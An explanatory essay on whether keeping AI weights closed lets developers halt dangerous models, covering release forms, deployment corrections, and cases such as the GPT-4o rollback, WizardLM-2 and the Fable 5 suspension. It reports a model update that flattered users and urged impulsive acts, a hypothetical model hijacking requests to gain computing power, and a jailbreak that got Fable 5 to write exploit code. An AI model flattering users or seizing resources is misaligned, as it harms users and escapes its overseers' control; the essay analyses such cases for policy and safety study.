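# Closed AI development and the ability to halt dangerous systems

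## What closed development means, and the argument that it makes halting easier

Closed AI development is the practice of training an AI model and keeping its weights, the numbers that make it work, private. Outsiders can use the model only through a service the developer controls, if at all. The alternative is to publish the weights for anyone to download. Companies have commercial reasons for staying closed, and they also cite safety. One safety argument is that a developer who holds the only copies of a model can switch it off if it proves dangerous, which nobody can do once strangers have copied the weights many thousands of times. This argument rests on several premises, some of which have little to do with who holds the weights.

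### Weights and the forms of release

Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research guided by more than 100 experts, describes them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for their own purposes, without having to ask someone else for access as people without the weights must.

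A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses. Other people get hosted access, which means they use an app or have their software send requests through an application programming interface (API), while the model runs on servers the provider controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. "Open-weight" is a weaker description than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so nobody outside could rebuild the model from scratch. This difference hardly matters for halting, because a person with the weights can run the model without the training data.

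Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. The examples below come from a similar scale used by Bengio and colleagues. The last column is added here to show what matters for halting.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer end it? |
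|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | There is no outside access to end |
| Hosted app | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Train a customised version on the provider's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes, customised versions included |
| Downloadable weights | Run, modify and share copies | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
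| Weights, data and code under a licence | Also study how the developer trained the model | BLOOM (BigScience) | No; the licence forbids some uses but recalls no copies |

A developer's ability to withdraw a model depends on whether others have downloaded its weights. Several intermediate forms of release try to keep some benefits of openness without giving up that ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists staged release, structured access for vetted researchers and auditors, and controlled download for approved users, and recommends restricted forms of release for models whose risks are tolerable only with precautions. Structured access can leave the weights on the developer's servers, but controlled download gives approved users a copy, so the developer can withdraw the model only as long as every one of them keeps the file private. Kapoor, Bommasani and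 colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, as a demonstration of how hard it is to enforce limits on who holds a model's weights.

Models in the first row of the table are still in use. Developers run models inside their own organisations before release, and sometimes without any release, a practice known as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that develop them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use differs from public use in how the company configures the model, the privileged access it gives the model, and the stakes of the work. Outsiders also see little of internal use, so it does not produce the public complaints that often lead a company to respond when a released product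 misbehaves.

### Three senses of control and five kinds of halt

"Central control" can mean three things in this debate. In the narrowest sense, a developer controls its own model by deciding who may use it, what it should refuse, and when access ends. Every closed developer has this control, however many developers there are. In a wider sense, a few developers control the most capable models because nobody else can build or obtain models as capable. In the widest sense, one authority controls all development. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines such a regime, in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance.

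Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A developer that controls its own model has no control over a rival's. A single authority might permit open weights for weak models while forbidding all developers, including closed ones, to train dangerous models. Control by a few leaders has both benefits and risks, as the philosopher Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017. If openness intensified the competition around the arrival of advanced AI, the winner might be unable to take any safety measure that slowed it down. But openness might also keep a small group from monopolising the benefits. Bostrom added that openness has many dimensions. A developer can, for example, keep its weights private while publishing its safety methods and goals.

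Halts also differ in what they stop. A developer can stop a training run before the model is finished. It can stop its own staff and automated systems from using the model. It can end public access by withdrawing the model or replacing it with an earlier version (a rollback). Someone might try to stop every copy of a model, wherever it runs. Governments might stop development across the field.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) draws a related distinction between restricting training, restricting post-training (the refinement that follows the main run) and restricting inference (running the finished model). Once a dangerous model exists, restricting training is too late to stop it, and regulators have to control the machines that run it, which is far harder than not training the model in the first place. *The Closing Window* warns that they would have to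 consolidate and monitor even small clusters of chips, and that this might prove prohibitively difficult.

Closed weights make no difference to several of these halts. A developer that intends to publish its weights can abort a training run, or stop using the model internally before publication, just as easily as one that does not. Keeping its weights private also does not stop anyone else's research. Closed weights do matter for halting public access and the use of copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to a previous version after external evaluation found that the updated model was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads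 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but the faulty copies would have kept working.

### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument for closed development runs as follows.

1. The holder of a closed model can withdraw it from those who use it.
2. Staged release and consistent testing reveal danger while few people have access.
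3. The holder notices the danger and acts.
4. No working copy or equivalent of the model remains elsewhere.
5. Leaving this power with the holder does less harm than the halts prevent.

Therefore developers should keep powerful models closed.

People who make the argument in conversation usually have premise 1 in mind, and it is the strongest of the five. Kapoor and colleagues, who set out the benefits of open models at length, agree that closed developers can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access to a model that people misuse. Premise 3 covers whether they do so in practice, which depends more on incentives than on engineering.

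Premise 4 is harder to support, because one developer's control over its own model is not enough to secure it. Even if a company withdraws a model completely, another developer's model may do the same job. Casper and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than one year on prominent benchmarks. In one sensitive area the gap has been narrower. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in weapons-relevant biology, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. A single test of one skill does not show that the two models are equally dangerous, but it does show that withdrawing the closed one might remove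 less of the risk than its developer hoped. To secure premise 4, a defender of the argument has to move from control by one developer to control by a few, or by a single authority. Each of these moves concentrates power, which makes premise 5 harder to defend.

The first four premises also have to hold together, and a made-up example shows what that costs. Suppose that a closed model is in fact dangerous. Let the probability that someone detects the danger in time be 0.8. Given detection, let the developer act with probability 0.8. Given action, let the technical stop work with probability 0.95. Given all of this, let the probability that no copy or equivalent remains elsewhere be 0.7. These figures are invented and measure nothing. Multiplied in the order in which the events would happen, they give

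0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.43,

so the halt succeeds about 43% of the time, although no single step fails more often than three times in ten.

Each of the four probabilities is conditional on the steps before it, so estimating them separately and multiplying them would miss how they are connected. A developer who takes six months to detect a danger gives rivals that long to build an equivalent system and thieves that long to steal the original, so slow detection lowers the last probability as well as the first. A flagrant danger is both easier to detect and harder for the developer to ignore.

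In this example, improving the off switch would help little, because it already has a 0.95 probability of working. A perfect switch would raise the overall probability only to 45%, while certainty that nothing equivalent existed elsewhere would raise it to 61%. Other invented numbers would give different totals, but whenever the switch already works nearly every time, the remaining doubt is about whether people detect the danger, whether they choose to act, and whether an equivalent system survives elsewhere.

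If the developer has published the weights, the last factor falls towards zero. It may not reach zero, because Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers. But a motivated person needs only one surviving copy. If the factor is 0.02, the product cannot exceed 2%, even with perfect detection and perfect resolve.

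Open weights might still raise the first factor, the probability of detection, because more people can examine the model, and in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the safety measures around closed models can prevent some research, and that closed developers regularly retire the versions on which earlier findings depend. Bengio and colleagues think wide access makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

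However, developers of open-weight models do not by default see how people use them, so a pattern of misuse that a host might spot in its logs can go unnoticed. Openness therefore makes faults in a model easier to find but abuse harder to find, and it could raise or lower the overall chance of detection. Even on the generous assumption that this chance rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the product of the invented probabilities for a model already in circulation is about 1.4%.

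That comparison is unfair to open weights in one respect. Until publication, a developer that plans to release its weights is in the same position as a closed one and can still call the release off. Suppose that, of the 0.8 probability of detection, 0.6 comes from testing before release and the rest from experience afterwards. The open developer then halts successfully before publication in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 32%, of cases, and almost never afterwards. The closed developer still halts successfully in 43%. On these figures, closed weights raise the chance of a successful halt by 11 percentage points, entirely because of dangers found only after release. The advantage shrinks if testing beforehand is thorough and grows if models' faults mostly appear in use, as GPT-4o's did. This is also why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* treats irreversibility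 as a reason to take more care before an open release, and why Özcan and colleagues would have developers decide how far to open each model based on its demonstrated safety rather than a general preference for open or closed.

Premise 5 compares harms, so it is not part of the multiplication. It is true if the extra probability of a successful halt, times the harm that halt would avert, exceeds the extra harm from leaving the decision with a few companies or officials. A 43% chance of a successful halt may justify giving them that much power if the halt would avert a catastrophe, but may not if the danger is modest.

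### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

A public dispute in the summer of 2026 involved several of these premises. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, it began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against such models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories.

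Supporters of open weights argue, partly on economic grounds, that they let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, sustain competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. On safety, they concede the central point that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they don't think this justifies a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that when more people examine a model, more people find and repair its weaknesses. They also say closed models are "not inherently safe", because intruders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a small number of closed models, they add, creates single points of failure.

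Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, had not signed. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His chief worry was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. He thought it irrelevant to this risk whether anyone published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trained in secret. His second worry was that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones in these respects, because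 it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because once released they "cannot be withdrawn". Even so, he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would accomplish nothing, since legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to do harm. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (the training of one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

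The two sides agree that nobody can recall released weights, but they disagree about how much that matters when defenders have the same model. If defenders can find and patch a weakness quickly, the inability to halt matters less. Amodei accepted much of what the letter claims about access, competition and customers' control, but he doubted that broad access necessarily favours defence. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly and with widely available materials, while defence against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing to settle such questions. His position is therefore more limited than the five-premise argument, because he relied on the irreversibility of open release but did not conclude that every powerful model should stay closed.

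Both open and closed developers signed the letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google, which both offer mostly closed models, joined over the weekend after it appeared. The day before publication, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A company can consistently hold that view and keep its own best model closed. By signing, OpenAI opposed restrictions on open weights in general, but it did not commit to releasing the weights of its flagship models, and it kept the power to withdraw those models.

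## Withdrawing a model from use: hosted services compared with released weights

A developer that keeps a model closed can restrict or end access at several points between the user and the chips that run the model.

### From a user's request to the model and back

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find the fault in a piece of code. Her software sends the code over the internet with a key that identifies her employer's account. The provider's servers check the key and how much the account has used that hour. A classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests as acceptable or unacceptable, may then screen the text. The provider adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt) and chooses which version of the model will answer. The weights come into use only at this point, when chips in a data centre compute the reply. Another classifier may screen the reply before it is sent,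 and the provider may keep a record of the exchange, which its staff can search for misuse. The order of these steps varies between providers.

The host of a model can intervene at every stage of serving it. It can cancel a user's API key, lower their hourly usage limit, make the classifier stricter, rewrite the system prompt, send requests to a weaker model or shut down the servers. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer is subject to none of these controls unless they add them, and they can remove any they add.

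The provider can use the key to identify the paying account, but not the person using the model. If the programmer's employer has built an app on the model and sold it to other firms, the provider does not know who uses that app. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to dangers that emerge after release, note that such indirect users may be hard to identify unless companies check their customers' identities and share the data.

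Many customers also reach a model through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers other developers' models on Amazon's servers, so the developer has to ask Amazon to end access. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of who hosts each model and who has full access to it, and to require any partner that holds the weights to carry out the developer's decisions.

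The provider also cannot take back an answer the model has already given. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained a pathogen design from a model and circulated it widely. Closing that user's account may prevent them from obtaining another design, but it does not stop the first from circulating.

### Limits on access, and four kinds of shutdown

The same framework sorts a host's options, which it calls deployment corrections, into five groups.

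| Group | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities | Reduce how much text the model can take in at once, reset long sessions, filter outputs, restrict fine-tuning or autonomous action |
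| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions of the model, cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, power it off, decommission it, or bar its redeployment pending review |

O'Brien and colleagues expect hosts to combine these restrictions according to the danger. Hosts might filter the outputs of a model that could reveal dangerous biological designs. They might limit how often a model can be used if the danger is mass-produced misinformation, since much of that harm comes from volume. A host can also cut off the general public but keep the model running for an approved list of users, such as emergency services or energy companies.

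Further training usually leaves a dangerous capability in place, although developers sometimes speak of removing it this way. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting its ability to produce them, so a user who gets round the training may find the ability intact.

The four kinds of shutdown differ in what remains afterwards. Market removal ends customers' access, but the developer keeps the weights and can restore the service. The removal may have to include older versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Powering off disconnects the part of the data centre where the model runs, so it also stops a model that is dangerous merely by running. Decommissioning destroys the data, systems or equipment associated with the model. It is the only one of the four that protects against later theft from the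 developer, and the hardest to undo. A moratorium on redeployment prevents the developer from returning the model to use until an independent review approves it.

Someone also needs the authority to choose among these options at short notice. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to gain computing power. Once users have marked more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule suspends access for all but essential customers. The fault continues among those customers and the chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night security team consults a prepared plan and shuts the model down completely. This works only because the company had already decided who could give the order. O'Brien and colleagues say that all of these measures assume users reach the model through an interface, and that the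 restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models.

### Tay, Galactica and GPT-4o

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took Galactica, a model for scientific writing, offline after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as evidence that companies do withdraw faulty models, but note that neither had been public long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They expect later withdrawals to be harder, as more customers build models into their products and use them for more sensitive work. A sudden shutdown can break those products, and in some industries it might lead to deaths. They recommend that customers arrange a fallback in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and that contracts explicitly allow the developer to withdraw the model.

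OpenAI had a previous version to fall back on when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were to get it later on Tuesday.

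About four days therefore passed between the end of the rollout and the end of the rollback. The rollback took one of those days, and OpenAI spent most of the rest discovering the problem. Before launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. However, the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who trialled the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. It suspected that several changes had combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

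Rolling back an update is easier than withdrawing a model altogether, since nobody loses the service. OpenAI could replace the faulty version everywhere within a day because it controlled what ChatGPT's users received, but the same control had also let it send them the faulty version within two days. People who run downloaded weights don't receive corrections automatically, but they wouldn't have received this faulty update automatically either.

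### Microsoft's attempt to take back WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers announced the WizardLM-2 family of language models and published the weights of two of them on Hugging Face. The larger had 141 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and the smaller about 7 billion. Microsoft took the weights down a few hours later. In posts on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, the team apologised and explained that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before any release. It promised to finish the test quickly and publish the models again. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quoted an employee who said that a Deployment Safety Board normally has to approve each model before publication.

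Several people had downloaded the weights before Microsoft removed them from GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that they uploaded copies to the same two sites. The licence allowed this, because Microsoft had published both models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute the material. The owner cannot revoke the licence from people who keep to its terms.

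Copies were still available more than two years after the takedown. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page for one re-upload of the larger model showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Such counts can include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people may be much smaller. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still offered the model as a paid service, at 62 cents per million tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anyone can therefore still get hosted access to the model, and Microsoft cannot end that access because it is not the host.

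Nothing suggests that this did much harm. OctoAI, a hosting company that had put the larger model online just before Microsoft withdrew it, kept offering it and said the takedown had even increased demand, as Reddit users clamoured for a model they presumed to be toxic. OctoAI also commissioned its own toxicity test, in which WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and its base model 89.46 (higher is better). On a small set of 50 adversarial prompts, WizardLM-2 passed 96% and the base model passed all of them. OctoAI was selling access, so it had an interest in a good result, and the test measured offensive language, not the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft's missed test was a lapse in procedure, but the recall would have failed in the same way if the model had been dangerous.

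The team had also announced a third model, with 70 billion parameters, due for release in the following days. Microsoft could keep that one out of use just by not publishing it.

### What a takedown or an update can still do

Removing weights from the main sites mostly deters casual misusers, and it matters most in the first hours, before many copies exist. The effect also depends on how consistently the sites act. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. Anyone who wants a model removed has to persuade Hugging Face, and then every other site that has a copy.

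Cloud companies may have more influence than download sites over the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues observe that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters that cloud companies own, partly because big models need more memory than one chip provides. The larger WizardLM-2, for example, has 141 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone take up 282 gigabytes and need at least four data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such hardware, so most would have to rent it, and the cloud company could refuse. The 7-billion-parameter version needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card for a home computer, so its users don't need a cloud company. Compression can also shrink the larger model considerably, with some loss of quality. To refuse service, a cloud company would also first have to find out which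 model its customer was running.

If a developer publishes corrected weights with a clear warning, responsible businesses will probably switch, and services that always fetch the newest version will switch automatically. If the danger is an accidental fault, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, this could remove most of the harm. Updates do little against deliberate misuse, because a person who wants the dangerous version has no reason to install the safer one.

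### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, June 2026 was the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers and other safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities.

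Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive that cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. That evening Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

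The withdrawal took hours. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported shortly after midnight that Anthropic had disabled all access late on Friday. Pingoru, a site that tracks service disruptions, reproduces in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) a notice that Amazon posted at 9:26pm Eastern Time, four hours and five minutes after the directive arrived. Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice does not show exactly when the models stopped responding. The State of AI reported that sessions in progress failed with errors, that new requests went to a weaker model, and that Microsoft's services lost the models in the same way.

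Anthropic may have had even less time than that. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source close to the company told Fortune the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. If that is correct, and the 90 minutes began when the directive arrived, the deadline was 6:51pm, more than two and a half hours before Amazon's notice.

Four hours is fast for withdrawing a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had received, and part of that time presumably went on reading the order and deciding how to comply. But it would be far too slow for some other failures. O'Brien and colleagues recall that in 2012 a fault in Knight Capital's trading software lost the firm $440 million in under an hour. An automatic trigger would have to cut off access to a model that failed that quickly, before any official could write an order.

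The timing also made this withdrawal easier than many would be. Fable had been public for three days, as long as Galactica, and most of its customers had been using another model the week before. Some businesses had software that automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model, but they could fall back on Opus 4.8. The suspension is therefore little evidence about O'Brien and colleagues' worry, which concerned models that customers have come to rely on over months or years.

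### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive required a limit on users, the first group in O'Brien and colleagues' list. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic could not apply the user limit because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

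A host can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but the order depended on citizenship. It covered a French engineer in Chicago but not an American on holiday in Paris. Requests from other companies' software were even harder to screen. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the restriction could extend to any internal tool, automated agent or product that passed text to the models. It could also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gains access to controlled technology without leaving the United States. To block only the users covered by the order, Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship of its customers' employees and, in some cases, its customers' customers.

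Anthropic could have cut everyone off and then readmitted people who proved they were American, but that would have needed a system for checking documents, which nobody could build in an evening. The government's first relaxation, on 26 June, resembled an approved list, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. A host's finer controls depend on its information about its users, and without that information it may have to choose between stopping everyone and stopping nobody.

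### What the jailbreak report showed

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic says that the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had already said on the night of the shutdown that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and previously known.

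Anthropic obeyed the recall but disputed it. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a range of dangerous abilities. Before launch, testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so treating each one as grounds for a recall would halt nearly all new releases. It had expected some safeguards to fail, so it tried to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and monitored for successful ones, keeping customers' data for 30 days to do so. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

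If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension did not make any of the abilities in the Amazon report unavailable, since anyone could have used Opus 4.8 that same evening. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in that report, and Anthropic ran it on its own product. An official might reasonably have worried more about the model's other abilities than about these examples. Fable's safeguards restricted access to the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had bypassed some of those safeguards soon after launch. Withdrawing a hosted model is reversible, which strengthens the case for stopping first and investigating afterwards. But the directive gave no details of the government's concern, and Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the concern was well founded, and the speed of the shutdown is not evidence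 either way.

### How Fable came back

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds regained access soon afterwards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision to lift the controls (Bove, 2026). It followed security commitments by Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

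The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic had set the old ones to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only something harmless. It maintains that the Amazon technique got no further than this safety margin. The new classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, by Anthropic's measurement, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

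Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The return does not settle who was right in June. The government may have secured a fix for a real weakness, or it may have accepted a modest change as a way to reverse a mistake.

The repair does show an advantage of hosting. Anthropic could change what users got from Fable by adding a check to the processing of their requests, and the change applied to every user as soon as the service resumed. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, anyone who downloaded them could have run the model without classifiers. The safeguards trained into the model would have remained, but people with the weights could have tried to remove them by further training. Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, publishing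 one would have meant publishing most of the other.

An export order would also have achieved much less against published weights. It might have stopped American companies from hosting the model, but copies already abroad would have kept working, and three days is far longer than the few hours in which people copied WizardLM-2. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn recalled that earlier American attempts to control software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, generally failed. People could copy encryption programs, whereas Fable's users could only connect to a model on someone else's computer. The order worked because the companies running Fable obeyed it, which a thief with a stolen copy would have had no reason to do.

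## Staged release: widening access step by step

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the general public because it had released the model to them all at once. A developer that keeps the weights can instead widen access gradually and stop while few people have it. The second premise of the halting argument relies on this, since a danger discovered among a thousand users does less harm than the same danger among a hundred million.

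### Four ways to widen access

Staged release means releasing a model to successively larger groups, or in successively stronger versions, with a decision at each step to continue or stop. Solaiman adds that developers use the time between stages to watch for malicious activity and study possible harms. A rollout that is merely slow is therefore not a staged release. OpenAI sent out its sycophantic GPT-4o update over two days, but users' complaints didn't convince the company there was a problem until three days after the rollout began, when everyone had the new version.

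Developers can widen four things, alone or in combination, and they cannot always go back a step.

| What widens | Example | Can the developer go back a step? |
|---|---|---|
| The group of users | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Yes, by closing accounts |
| The strength of the version | GPT-2 (2019) | No, because OpenAI published the weights of each version; it could only hold back the next |
| The functions users can reach | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes, by switching functions off |
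| The form of access, from hosted to downloadable | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Only until the weights are public |

### What a stage can reveal

Suppose a fault in a hosted model harms one user in 100,000. If the developer admits 1,000 people, the chance that the fault harms any of them is about 1%. With 300,000 users, the chance is about 95%, and the fault will have harmed around three people. If the developer had instead released the model straight to 100 million users, it would have learned of the same fault from around 1,000 victims.

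Similar arithmetic gives a guide to how fast a developer can widen access. If *n* people have used a model without a single case of some harm, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the harm strikes fewer than about 3 in every *n* users. Let the next stage be *g* times as large. The expected number of cases in it is then below

*gn* × 3/*n* = 3*g*,

whatever the size of the first group. A tenfold step risks about 30 cases at most. A leap from 1,000 users to 100 million is a step of 100,000, and the limit rises to 300,000 cases.

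The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, that somebody recognises every case, and that 30 cases are tolerable. The last assumption may hold for bad advice about a recipe, but not for workable instructions for a pandemic virus, where a developer cannot wait for someone to be harmed before acting. Staged release can still help by keeping the model away from people who would want such instructions while testers look for the dangerous ability directly.

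Limited access gives little protection unless someone monitors how the model is used. If nobody reads the logs or talks to the users, a month without reported problems is no evidence of safety. The developer also needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop the release, because a team that wants to launch can explain away almost any warning. The developer must also be able to return to the previous stage, or the warning will come too late for everyone who already has the model.

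### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but published only the smallest version. According to an essay from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. It also wanted to start a discussion about what researchers should publish. In May it adopted a plan for staged release, and by November it had published all four versions.

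| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the model in partnership with OpenAI. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model had further training. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how extremists might use the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, explains that the pauses allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the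 models grew.

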